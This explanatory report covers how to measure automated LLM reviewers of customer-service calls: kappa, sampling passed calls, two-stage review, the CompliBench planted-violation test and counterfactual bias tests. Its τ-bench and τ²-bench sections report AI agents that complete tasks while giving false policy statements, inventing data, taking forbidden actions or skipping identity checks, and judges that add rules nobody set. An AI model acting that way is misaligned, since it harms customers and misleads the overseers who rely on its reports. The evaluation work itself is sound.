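The airline's reviewer flags 3.41 per cent of calls and the true rate is 0.5 per cent, so chance agreement is 96.1 per cent. Kappa is (96.9 − 96.1) / (100 − 96.1), or 0.21 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The program that passes everything has a kappa of 0, which reflects its worth more fairly than its raw agreement does.

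But kappa changes with the prevalence of violations, even if the reviewer's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. On a test set where half the calls contained violations, the same rates would give a kappa of 0.82. A company that sees 0.82 in testing and 0.21 in live use might wrongly conclude that the reviewer has deteriorated.

With very few flags, a single call can change kappa greatly. If two people listen to the same 200 calls and each flags one, kappa is 1 when they flag the same call. When they flag different calls, kappa falls just below zero, even though they still agree on 99 per cent of the calls. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes the same effect, with high agreement and a negative kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that this is partly because kappa doesn't distinguish raters who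 pass most calls because most calls are fine from raters who pass them out of habit.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently label 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. The two agreed on 90 per cent of them but would have agreed on 74 per cent by chance, so kappa was 0.61 (95 per cent interval 0.33 to 0.83). One person found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so they agreed on only half of the 16 conversations that either flagged. For rare failures, this overlap is more informative than the 90 per cent or the kappa, and it is easy to report. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had caught a real defect that the other had missed.

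Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by Youden's J, which is recall minus false alarm rate and does not change with prevalence. In one of their examples, judge A has a recall of 76 per cent and a false alarm rate of 15 per cent, while judge B has a recall of 57 per cent and a false alarm rate of 8 per cent. Judge A has the higher J, 0.61 compared with 0.49, even though judge B has the higher accuracy.

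J suits their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave, but it is less suitable for choosing a reviewer whose flags people have to check. On the airline's 100,000 calls, judge A would find 95 more violations than judge B and raise 6,965 more false alarms, about 73 for each extra violation. That might be worth it for dangerous medical advice, but probably not for a wrong refund date. J can't reflect this difference because it gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of the false alarm rate, even though at this prevalence the first is 5 calls and the second is 995. It is better to report recall and the false alarm rate separately, with the expected numbers of missed violations and false alarms.

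### Checking the calls that passed

If human reviewers check only flagged calls, they can measure the automated reviewer's precision but not its recall. They can count the 425 violations it found, but the 75 it missed are among the 96,590 calls that nobody checked. They cannot tell from the flagged calls whether recall is 85 per cent or 30 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent that is an extreme case. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 generated test conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not help here, because a flag rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or less whatever the true defect rate is. People had to read conversations that had passed the gate to find the defects.

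A small clean sample doesn't prove much either. If a share π of calls contains a failure, the chance of seeing none in n random calls is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean sample at 95 per cent confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for side effects in small medical trials. For 300 calls the bound is 0.99 per cent, and the common shortcut 3/n gives 1 per cent. If 300 randomly sampled calls contain no failures, the airline can therefore conclude that fewer than about 1 call in 100 contains a failure, but not that failures are absent. If 500 of 100,000 calls contained serious violations, a random sample of 300 would include none of them 22 per cent of the time.

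If the 300 calls are drawn only from calls that passed, the bound applies to the passed calls. One per cent of those 96,590 calls would be about 960 missed violations, so the reviewer's recall could be as low as 31 per cent. To lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, the airline would need about 3,000 clean calls.

All this assumes that human reviewers catch every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 calls with none recorded doubles to about 2 per cent.

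The airline can estimate prevalence more precisely by drawing 500 of its 2,000 human reviews from flagged calls and 1,500 from calls that passed. It then multiplies each group's violation rate by that group's share of all calls and adds the results. The 500 flagged calls should contain about 62 violations and the 1,500 passed calls about one. Splitting the reviews this way cuts the margin of error from ±0.31 to ±0.17 percentage points, although the estimate still depends on whether the sample of passed calls includes that one violation the automated review missed.

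Pinterest uses a finer version of this. Dobi and colleagues give each item a chance of selection that rises with its views and with a model's risk score, and never let that chance fall to zero. An item with ten times the usual chance counts for a tenth as much in the estimate. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In their simulation, the margin of error was almost three times as wide at the most extreme setting as at the setting they use, because a few low-risk violations then carried very large weights.

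### Two-stage review

To save money, a company can screen every call with a cheap classifier and send only the flagged ones to a more expensive model, such as a large LLM given the full refund policy. Violations make up 12 per cent of the flagged calls, compared with 0.5 per cent of all calls, so the LLM has far fewer compliant calls to rule out for each violation than it would if it reviewed every call.

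Suppose the airline's original reviewer is the classifier, and the LLM confirms 95 per cent of the real violations it receives and 5 per cent of the false alarms. The table also shows the classifier at a more sensitive setting, with 97 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false alarm rate.

| | Classifier alone | Classifier, then LLM | Sensitive classifier, then LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the LLM reads | 0 | 3,410 | 10,435 |
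| Violations found | 425 | 404 | 461 |
| False alarms | 2,985 | 149 | 498 |
| Precision | 12% | 73% | 48% |
| Recall | 85% | 81% | 92% |

Adding the LLM removes 95 per cent of the false alarms but also loses 21 real violations. Overall recall is the product of the two recalls, 0.85 × 0.95, so it cannot exceed the classifier's 85 per cent. Even a perfect LLM would not recover the 75 violations the classifier missed, because it never receives those calls.

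*A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations* measured the same trade-off in cancer screening. Giving a second blood test to patients who tested positive on the first lowered the false alarm rate from 9.0 to 0.7 per cent, but it also lowered the share of cancers found from 49.9 to 39.9 per cent.

The LLM's 5 per cent is probably optimistic if it comes from a test on ordinary calls. The false alarms it receives are calls that the classifier has already misjudged, and the cause, perhaps a garbled transcript, may also lead the LLM to misjudge them. If it confirms 30 per cent of the false alarms instead, 896 remain and precision drops to 31 per cent. *Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms* makes the general point that the accuracy figures of tests used in sequence should not be treated as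 independent. The airline should measure the LLM's accuracy on flagged calls.

Making the classifier more sensitive finds more violations but also raises more false alarms, which the LLM can then screen. For 100,000 calls, the sensitive setting finds 57 more violations and adds about $12 to the bill at $1.73 per 1,000 requests, the highest LLM price in Dialpad's comparison. The larger burden is on staff, who have 959 calls to check instead of 553. Sending the classifier's uncertain verdicts to the LLM, as Dialpad's researchers suggest, can also recover some missed violations.

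## Tests with planted violations

To find out how many violations its reviewer missed on live calls, a company has to have people listen to calls that passed. In a test with planted violations, the testers make a simulated agent break a known rule at a known turn, so they can count how many violations the reviewer finds and misses. Yang and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the contact-centre software company Cresta released one such test, CompliBench, in April 2026. It contains 318 dialogues: 85 with an airline, 111 in healthcare and 122 in insurance. The average dialogue has 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

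### How the violations get in

Yang and colleagues took instructions from real companies, removed identifying details and had an LLM expand them into a larger stock of rules. For each dialogue, they drew a rule document from this stock and made a corrupted copy by replacing 30 per cent of the workflow steps and, half of the time, one conditional rule. For example, "tell the caller that a refund can take up to 20 days" might become "tell the caller that the refund will arrive within 5 days".

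One LLM plays the agent and follows the corrupted copy. Another plays the caller and steers the conversation towards the altered rules. A third picks the rule that governs each agent turn. If that rule was altered, the turn's reference label is "violation".

An altered rule had to change what the agent says, so that no reply could satisfy both the original and the altered version. Changing "provide at most 3 options" to "provide only 2 options" would fail this requirement, because an agent that offers two options obeys both. The requirement also excludes violations that leave no trace in the dialogue, such as the refund on a stranger's booking. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a separate test for such cases, where compliance depends on facts the agent cannot see.

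The researchers then selected for violations that were hard to detect. For each altered rule, an LLM rewrote the agent's reply. One LLM judge checked that the agent's behaviour had changed, and a second, given the original rule, looked for a violation. The researchers kept the altered rule only if the second judge missed the violation. Otherwise, they had the LLM try again, for up to three rounds.

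### Scores and results

The judge under test receives the original rules and the dialogue. For every agent turn, it must name the governing rule and decide whether the agent broke it. Yang and colleagues compute three scores:

- **Strict guideline accuracy** covers only compliant turns. A turn counts as correct if the judge names the right rule and marks the turn compliant.
- **Violation detection accuracy** covers only violated turns. A turn counts as correct if the judge flags it, whichever rule it names. This is recall, measured per turn.
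- **Conversation-level accuracy** is the share of dialogues in which the judge gets both the rule and the verdict right on every turn.

Each model judged every dialogue four times. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the three domains, in per cent.

| Judge | Compliant turns correct | Violations detected | Whole dialogues correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 to 92 | 91 to 95 | 49 to 57 |
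| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 87 to 89 | 87 to 89 | 39 to 51 |
| GPT-5 | 92 to 93 | 78 to 84 | 28 to 47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 86 to 90 | 82 to 86 | 34 to 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 to 87 | 82 to 90 | 21 to 39 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73 to 79 | 87 to 93 | 18 to 26 |
| GPT-4o | 83 to 90 | 51 to 57 | 11 to 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 44 to 49 | 26 to 32 | 1 to 2 |

Gemini 3 Pro found the most violations in every domain, but even it got only about half of the dialogues entirely right. GPT-5 missed roughly one violation in five. These models date from early 2026 or before. There appear to be no CompliBench scores for newer models, which may well do better.

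The whole-dialogue scores understate how well the judge would do for some uses, because it also has to name the right rule. In one insurance dialogue, the caller asks for a human, the agent transfers the call, the caller thanks the agent and the agent says a polite goodbye. GPT-5 correctly marked the goodbye as compliant but assigned it to the rule about transfers instead of the rule about closing a call. That error alone makes the whole dialogue count as wrong. It would matter to a company that counts which rules its agent breaks most often, but not to one that only wants to know which calls contain a violation.

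### Detection and false alarms

Because violation detection accuracy is measured only on turns that contain a violation, a judge could score 100 per cent by flagging everything. Yang and colleagues tested reward models, which score replies and usually learn from people's preferences between them, and some came close to flagging everything. One small reward model, internlm2-1.8b-reward, caught 90 to 96 per cent of violations, about as many as Gemini 3 Pro, but it also flagged 75 to 86 per cent of compliant turns. Another, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, was right on at least 95 per cent of compliant turns but caught fewer than half of the violations.

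The paper gives no separate false alarm rate for the LLM judges, but their strict guideline accuracy puts an upper limit on it. A judge can get a compliant turn wrong either by flagging it or by naming the wrong rule, so the false alarm rate cannot exceed the total error rate on compliant turns. That limit is about 8 per cent for GPT-5, 12 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 27 per cent for Kimi K2.5. In a manual review of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns, 57 per cent involved naming the wrong rule. If the verdict was still correct in all of those cases and the other errors were false alarms, GPT-5's false alarm rate would be a little over 3 per cent.

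Even a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent per turn is high for a phone call. If errors are independent, a judge with that rate would flag at least one turn in 26 per cent of faultless calls with ten agent turns. At 8 per cent, it would flag at least one turn in 57 per cent of them. A company using such a judge on live calls, where serious violations are rare, would have to limit it to a few important rules or have a second model check the flags.

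### A small trained judge against large general ones

Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, was among the weakest judges in the test before Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,400 examples from the airline domain. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning for each example after seeing the correct label, so Qwen3-8B learned from explanations of correct answers rather than GPT-5's own verdicts. This helps explain how it could outperform GPT-5.

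The trained model beat GPT-5 in all three domains, both at detecting violations and at judging whole dialogues, but GPT-5 was 3 to 6 percentage points ahead on compliant turns. Gemini 3 Pro detected more violations than the trained model in all three domains and judged more whole dialogues correctly in healthcare and insurance. In the airline domain, the trained model judged 51 per cent of whole dialogues correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 49 per cent, a difference of about two dialogues out of 85.

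The model had seen no healthcare or insurance examples in training, so its results there suggest it learned something general about checking rules. But the test dialogues in all three domains came from the same generator as the training examples, so the model may have learned how that generator words a planted violation.

There is some evidence that such traces exist. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple word-count models that never see the rules could tell violations from compliant text in public benchmarks. On CompliBench, the best of these models ranked a violation above a compliant example about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper rates CompliBench "borderline" and four of the other six benchmarks worse. It explains that labels tend to leak into the vocabulary when designers fix them before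 anyone writes the text. CompliBench was built in that order. This makes a high score less convincing, though it doesn't prove that the trained judge relies on word choice.

A more direct check is to keep the dialogue and change the rule so that it permits what the agent did. A judge that applies the rule should then reverse its verdict. Sadhu and colleagues tested guard models, which are classifiers that screen text for violations, in this way. One guard correctly cited the governing clause more than 90 per cent of the time but barely changed its verdict when they swapped the clause for a permissive one. The problem did not occur with step-by-step reasoning. The trained Qwen judge learned to reason before answering, so it might pass too, but Yang and colleagues report no such test. A company can check its own reviewer in an afternoon by reversing a few rules in the rubric and scoring the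 same calls again.

### Where the judges go wrong

Yang and colleagues categorised 208 of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns and 256 on violated turns. The most common error in both groups was matching the turn to the wrong rule, which accounted for 57 per cent of errors on compliant turns and 70 per cent on violated turns. This may do no harm on a compliant turn, as with the polite goodbye. On a violated turn, the agent's wrong behaviour looks like a legitimate step from another part of the script, so the judge matches it to that step and passes it.

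Most of GPT-5's other errors on compliant turns came from adding requirements that were not in the rules. It required exact wording where a paraphrase would do, or made up links between steps, for example by requiring the caller to say yes to one step before the agent could start the next. In one insurance dialogue, the caller wanted to cancel a policy "effective today" and the agent recorded 15 June 2024, the date of the conversation. GPT-5 flagged the turn because it classed the date as arbitrary. On violated turns, GPT-5 accepted something that only resembled the required action (16 per cent of errors) or overlooked evidence such as a missing request to upload a document (13 per cent).

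In one airline dialogue, GPT-5 was too lenient as the judge. A caller reports that the airline damaged her wheelchair and asks how to make a claim. The script says that if a caller reports damage to a mobility aid and wants compensation, the agent must "transfer to a human agent or claims workflow". The agent apologises, says it will file the claim now, and takes the caller through the damage report, the evidence and her contact details. It never transfers her. The reference label is "violated", but GPT-5 passed the turn because the agent had "started a claims workflow".

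Yang and colleagues count this as a clear miss, since handling a claim is different from transferring it. But the rule lists a claims workflow as one of two acceptable destinations, and someone who didn't know that the generator had altered the rule might well reach the same verdict as GPT-5. The rule would be unambiguous if it were worded "Transfer the caller and take no claim details yourself."

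The label is also debatable in an insurance dialogue where GPT-5 was supposedly too strict. The caller asks how to reach emergency services if something urgent comes up in future, and the agent replies with advice about self-harm and the number of a suicide crisis line. The script calls for that advice only when a customer expresses an intent to self-harm. GPT-5 flagged the turn for that reason, but the label is "compliant". Yet one kind of violation the researchers asked the generator to plant was behaviour that went beyond a conditional rule. The same remark could therefore be labelled compliant or a violation, depending on whether the generator had planted it.

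On balance, GPT-5 leaned towards leniency, missing 16 to 22 per cent of violations and misjudging at most 8 per cent of compliant turns. The paper describes judges as too strict on compliant turns and too lenient on violated ones, but the scoring partly guarantees this result, because the only possible error on a compliant turn is a false alarm and the only possible error on a violated turn is a miss.

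### What the scores mean for live calls

CompliBench contains only violations that another judge had already missed, so GPT-5 missing a fifth of them does not mean it would miss a fifth of violations on real calls. Suppose an LLM writes 1,000 altered rules and the screening judge catches 900 of the resulting violations, leaving 100 for the test. A reviewer that finds 80 of those 100, and 890 of the 900 easier ones, has a recall of 80 per cent in the test and 97 per cent overall.

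Other features of the test make it easier than live review. All the violations are visible in the text, no speech recogniser garbles it, and the simulated callers seek out the altered rules. More than a fifth of the agent's turns are violations, so a reviewer that misses one still has several chances to notice a problem with the call. A live call may contain only one violation. It is unknown whether these features outweigh the selection for difficulty, so real misses could be more or less common than the test suggests.

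Some of the labels may also be wrong. The researchers kept an altered rule whenever the screening judge found no violation, whether the judge had missed one or there was none to find. A human expert who checked 100 altered replies agreed with the screening judge on 84, but the paper doesn't separate the replies the researchers kept from those they rejected. The expert also reviewed 100 agent turns from finished dialogues and disagreed five times with the automated check that the agent had followed its assigned rule. If 5 per cent of labels were wrong, even a perfect judge would be marked wrong on about a third of dialogues with eight agent turns.

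Wu and Gong found a similar rate in their own test. They labelled each case in advance, then read all 600 runs that five models produced and changed 32 of the labels, or 5.3 per cent.

CompliBench is more useful for comparing judges, since they are all tested on the same dialogues with the same doubtful labels. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain large gaps, such as the one between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. To estimate how many violations go undetected in its own calls, a company could plant violations of its script, without filtering them for difficulty, and have people check the labels.

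### Completed tasks that hide broken rules

Many companies judge a call by whether the customer's request went through, and early tests of customer-service agents did much the same. In τ-bench, released in 2024, an LLM plays a shop or airline customer, and the agent has a written policy and a set of tools. The agent passes if the database ends up in the expected state, even if the agent skipped the identity check or told the customer something false.

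When Cao and colleagues applied their six conduct checks to agents on τ-bench's retail tasks, success rates fell sharply. They found that 27 to 78 per cent of successes, depending on the model, contained at least one violation. On the airline tasks, the checks lowered GPT-5's success rate from 60 to 44 per cent and Mistral-Large-3's from 40 to 9. Consistency fell even more. GPT-5 completed 58 per cent of retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24 per cent when every attempt also had to pass the checks. On the same measure, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 31 to 4 per cent.

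The models also broke rules in different ways, which affects what a reviewer needs. Nearly half of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations on the airline tasks were false statements about policy, so its reviewer needs the policy text. Mistral-Large-3 more often got the data wrong, such as by inventing flight details or miscalculating refunds, so its reviewer needs the tool log. GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action the policy forbids. A company that changes the model behind its agent may therefore also have to change its rubric.

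The share of successful conversations that contain a violation depends heavily on what counts as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a Microsoft Research tool that uses an LLM to extract every checkable rule from an agent's instructions and LLM judges to look for breaches. The researchers ran it on conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 48 of the 58 conversations where Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score for the task, AgentPex found that the agent had broken at least one rule.

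That is 83 per cent, but many of the breaches were trivial. By far the most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In one conversation, the agent correctly cancelled two of a customer's clashing flights but lost marks for remarking that her itinerary "now makes more sense". The same review also found seven cases in which o4-mini changed accounts without the required identity check. A single adherence score would not separate these from the trivial breaches. Sharma and colleagues warn that flagging every lapse would soon lead staff to ignore the alerts, and that an agent can lose marks twice for one mistake if the extracted rules overlap.

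A good adherence score doesn't guarantee a completed task either. Sharma and colleagues used the tool's score for rules about the agent's replies to predict which tasks had failed. At the threshold they chose, the score flagged only 48 per cent of the failures. Some failures, such as a wrong entry in the database, may not be visible in the conversation. A company has to measure task success and rule-following separately.

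*VoiceAgentEval* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that make outbound calls. It breaks each task into required steps and records which steps must come first. An LLM judge scores the agent on those steps and, separately, on eight general qualities such as naturalness and coherence. The test then combines the two scores into a weighted total, so a pleasant conversation can make up for a skipped step. A company that borrows the method should keep the two scores apart.

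Agents are most likely to leave the script when something goes wrong. Balaji and colleagues ran 703 simulated conversations and scored them using their strict rule on tool calls. With the whole script in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.87 when the customer had all the necessary details and the tools worked, 0.51 when a tool failed, and 0.31 when the customer lacked a required detail. Agents often carried on when the script required them to stop.

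Agents did much better when shown only one step of the script at a time. GPT-4o's score after a tool failure rose to 0.86, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored higher overall with this method than GPT-4o did with the full script (0.65 against 0.56). Some of the low scores arose because the simulated customer made up details or ended the conversation early. Even so, scores differed so much between smooth and disrupted conversations that a company testing its reviewer should include plenty of calls with failed tools and missing information, since smooth calls give a reviewer little practice at spotting an agent that should have stopped.

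### When the policy allows two readings

All these tests assume that the policy has one correct interpretation. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the τ²-bench policies clause by clause and found that ambiguous wording affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. One clause lets the agent offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. Agents took this to mean that they had to change or cancel the booking first, and withheld the compensation, but the reference answer includes it. On one of the two tasks that depend on this clause, three models failed all 12 attempts between them.

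GPT-5, the strongest model, succeeded in 32 per cent of attempts on the seven tasks and 64.5 per cent on the rest, while the gap for the other two models was about 5 percentage points. Cao takes this as evidence that the tasks are ambiguous and not simply hard, since a stronger model should cope better with hard tasks. The evidence is suggestive at best, with only seven tasks and four attempts at each, but the wording of the clauses supports Cao's interpretation.

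Correcting individual answers doesn't fix an ambiguous policy. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows customers to upgrade their cabin. It doesn't say whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. The next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, settled this separately for two tasks, allowing it in one and refusing it in the other. It left the policy unchanged, although one added sentence there would have settled both tasks.

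The retail policy also had gaps, but they affected no tasks because the shop's software blocked the disputed actions. The airline's tools did not check whether a customer was entitled to a cancellation or compensation, so each agent had to decide. A post-call reviewer has to interpret the same clauses, so its flags will depend as much on how it reads them as on what the agent did. Before a company measures its reviewer's accuracy, it should have two people apply the policy to the same difficult calls and rewrite any clause they disagree on.

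## Tests of whether irrelevant details change the verdict

A counterfactual test complements a test with planted violations by checking whether a reviewer's verdict changes when it shouldn't. The testers take a call, alter one detail irrelevant to the agent's conduct, such as the agent's name, and ask the reviewer the same question about both versions. If the verdict reverses, one of the two must be wrong. The test needs no reference labels, but it can't detect a mistake that the reviewer makes on both versions.

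In February 2026, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues published a test of this kind on 3,000 real call transcripts from 12 industries. The agents on these calls were people. The researchers had 18 LLMs answer yes-or-no questions that contact centres use in practice, and made 13 kinds of change in three groups:

- **Identity:** the human agent's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability
- **Context:** past review scores, earlier coaching notes, the human agent's role, the customer's profile, or details such as the weather
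- **Style:** directness, politeness, formality or expressed empathy

To vary identity and style, an LLM rewrote or added to some turns. To vary context, the researchers left the transcript unchanged and put a header above it, with lines such as "Customer Tier: VIP Platinum". Claude Sonnet 4 rejected rewrites that altered the meaning, and human checkers agreed that about 98 per cent of the remaining ones preserved it.

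### The flip rate and the score difference

The study uses two measures:

- **Counterfactual flip rate:** the share of pairs in which the yes-or-no verdict differs
- **Mean absolute score difference:** the average gap between the two scores in a pair, regardless of which is higher

When a change has more than two versions, the study compares every pair. Politeness has three versions: the original wording, a neutral one and a polite one. If a call's verdicts are yes, yes and no, two of the three pairs differ. The 6.9 per cent flip rate for politeness therefore means that about 10 per cent of calls did not get the same verdict on all three versions.

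LLMs can also give different answers to the same input. When the researchers reran the models on unchanged transcripts, an average of 3.8 per cent of verdicts changed. Their published flip rates include this randomness, so the last column of the table subtracts it to estimate roughly how much the altered detail contributed.

| Change | Flip rate, average of 18 models (%) | Above the rerun rate (points) |
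|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Religion, name only | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Gender | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Politeness | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Formality | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| Directness | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Expressed empathy | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Past review scores | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Religion, with phrases such as "Inshallah" | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| Customer's profile | 9.6 | 5.8 |
| Ethnicity, with dialect or cultural phrases | 9.7 | 5.9 |
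| Earlier coaching notes | 16.4 | 12.6 |

Coaching notes had by far the largest effect. The 16.4 per cent figure comes from notes such as "needs to improve empathy", although the study's abstract links it to "historical performance". Past scores alone gave 9.0 per cent. The researchers tried five kinds of note on each call, and the flip-rate formula implies that between 27 and 41 per cent of calls got a different verdict with at least one kind. The notes also moved the model's score for how much the human agent needed to improve by an average of 25.6 points out of 100, compared with 3.8 points for formality.

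Averaged over all the changes, the flip rate ranged from 5.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.0 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The share due to randomness also varied. DeepSeek-R1 had a flip rate of 10.9 per cent, but it also changed 9.0 per cent of its verdicts when rerun on the same input. Claude 3.5 Haiku had nearly the same flip rate, 10.6 per cent, but never changed its verdict on a rerun.

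Any edit to the input can change a close verdict, however, so a rerun is not a complete control. In another test, of eight of the models on 1,200 synthetic calls, a header about the weather, the technical setup or the call queue reversed 6.9 per cent of verdicts, more than past scores (5.5 per cent) or the customer's profile (5.9 per cent) did. Much of the apparent bias on those calls may therefore be sensitivity to any added text. Coaching notes again had the largest effect, reversing 12.3 per cent of verdicts.

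These rates come from a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers. Reversals may be rarer on live traffic, where most calls clearly pass. But even a reversal rate of 1 per cent would affect 1,000 of the airline's 100,000 calls, twice the number that contain a serious violation.

### When the altered detail does matter

Some of the study's rewrites changed more than they should have. In one example, the human agent says they are glad to help a caller with a payment. The "overly emotional" version adds that they will work together to "get your money back", although the agent explains later in the call that the payment can't be refunded. A reviewer that looks for unauthorised promises should change its verdict on this version.

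In another example, the human agent calls an apparent scam "a dime a dozen" story, a phrase meant to suggest that the agent is white. A reviewer could reasonably find that less sympathetic than the original. The disability rewrites add a short exchange in which the customer replies kindly. That reply is evidence about whether the customer had a positive experience, which is one of the study's own questions.

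Twenty of the 30 questions were subjective, and tone is relevant to some of them. One is whether the human agent matched the customer's tone, and sounding "robotic, scripted, or overly formal" counts against them. More formal wording can properly reverse that verdict, but it should never change the verdict on whether the human agent disclosed a customer's date of birth before the customer gave it. The averages combine both kinds of question, so the figures for style probably overstate how often the models were wrong to change their verdicts.

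### Model size, accuracy and fairness instructions

Larger models tended to have lower flip rates on the real calls. Amazon's largest Nova model reversed 6.9 per cent of its verdicts, the next largest 9.9 per cent, and the two smallest 10.8 and 10.2 per cent. On the synthetic calls, however, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 9.8 per cent, slightly more than Llama 3.2 3B at 9.1 per cent, while Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 5.8 per cent. A company should therefore test a reviewer on its own calls, especially because the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier.

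Accuracy was a poor guide to consistency. Four models matched the human labels on 79 to 83 per cent of questions, but their flip rates ranged from 6.3 to 10.9 per cent. A low flip rate doesn't show that a model is accurate either, because a program that always answered yes would have a flip rate of zero and get half the questions in this test set right.

The researchers also told eight models to ignore identity, background information and style. The flip rate fell by 2.4 percentage points on average, with individual results ranging from a 4.2-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. Impartiality may not explain all of the improvement, because the new instructions also told the models to answer no whenever the transcript lacked explicit evidence. Having a default answer for doubtful cases would reduce flips by itself. For past scores and coaching notes, it is simpler for a company to leave them out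 of the prompt.

### Reviewing the same call twice

If a review has ten questions and each answer has an independent 3.8 per cent chance of changing on a rerun, at least one answer would differ on about 32 per cent of calls.

The Observe.AI figure appears to be the only published rerun rate for customer calls. Other studies suggest that repeatability depends on the judge's task. Choosing the better of two answers is relatively unstable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 13.6 per cent of such choices changed between identical runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each with its randomness setting at zero. The average flip rate was 6.4 per cent, and all the flips came from 10 pairs.

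Verdicts are often more stable when the judge assesses a single item against fixed criteria, which is closer to post-call review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 per cent of the time. In *CLEV* (2025), a GPT model judged 100 answers five times and gave each answer the same true-or-false verdict every time, although its explanations often cited different facts. But an LLM judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave consistent verdicts on only 71 of 82 items.

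*The Stability Trap* (2026) comes closest to script adherence because it tests LLMs that audit whether instructions were followed. On eight checks, raw agreement stayed above 97 per cent over up to 25 runs. On one check, raw agreement was 99.8 per cent, but Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two ratings, was only 0.58. This can happen when nearly every verdict is the same.

Poor transcripts can make verdicts less repeatable. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) compared accurate transcripts with the output of speech recognisers. Two models scored almost as consistently on the recognisers' text as on the accurate transcripts, but Llama 3.1 8B, already the least consistent, became much less so.

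An overall score can stay the same while individual verdicts change, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, changed a judge's instructions to put accuracy first. The share of prompts with changed outcomes was 6.7 percentage points higher than in reruns with the original instructions, but the overall score barely moved. The airline's monthly flag rate could likewise stay the same while the reviewer flagged different calls.

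The wording of the rubric can also change the verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how often each of 25 judges agreed with itself when a request was reworded and when the same request was rerun. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most on the one with an ordered scale. This is a reason to prefer yes-or-no questions to ratings from 1 to 5, and to repeat the accuracy tests after rewriting a rubric.

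A company can save money by repeating only the close decisions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, a decision model judged chemistry answers five times. It changed 2.9 per cent of its verdicts at least once, and the average probability for each of these was between 0.4 and 0.6. The airline could run such cases several times and take the majority verdict, or send them to a person. Repetition reduces randomness but not bias. Claude 3.5 Haiku would have given the same answer every time, even when an irrelevant detail had determined it.

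### Why a polite AI agent could be overrated

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues scored human agents, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference. This is most plausible for the customer's profile, past scores and tone, because an LLM judge would receive the same words whether the agent was a human or an AI. Past scores could distort results more with an AI agent, because a company might attach last month's poor result to every call the agent takes, and any effect would then skew the whole month's figures. Identity matters less for AI agents, but companies give voice agents names and accents, and a reviewer's response to the name could skew a comparison between two personas.

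The study doesn't report whether politeness and empathy raised or lowered verdicts, but evidence from written answers suggests that they raise them. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), judges chose the more assertive of two answers about 65 per cent of the time, the friendlier one 64 per cent and the more polite one 63 per cent. Those answers may also have been better in other ways.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) changed the formatting but not the content. Four of five LLM judges preferred the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for people. Call transcripts have no such formatting, but the result shows that presentation alone can affect LLM judges more than it affects people. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), summarising earlier research, warns that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

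An automated reviewer's bias toward politeness would help some human agents and hurt others, because they vary in warmth. An AI agent can be courteous on every call, so the same bias would raise all its scores. A company comparing its AI agent with its human staff might mistake those higher scores for better adherence to the script.

Even an unbiased reviewer could overrate the refund call if it used Observe.AI's questions. To pass the question about whether the human agent resolved the issue, a call needs a resolution and an acknowledgement from the customer, such as "okay" or "thanks", and the refund call has both. It would also pass the question about the customer's experience, since the caller showed no dissatisfaction. The reviewer could also underrate an agent that reads a required notice word for word, by marking it down for sounding scripted.

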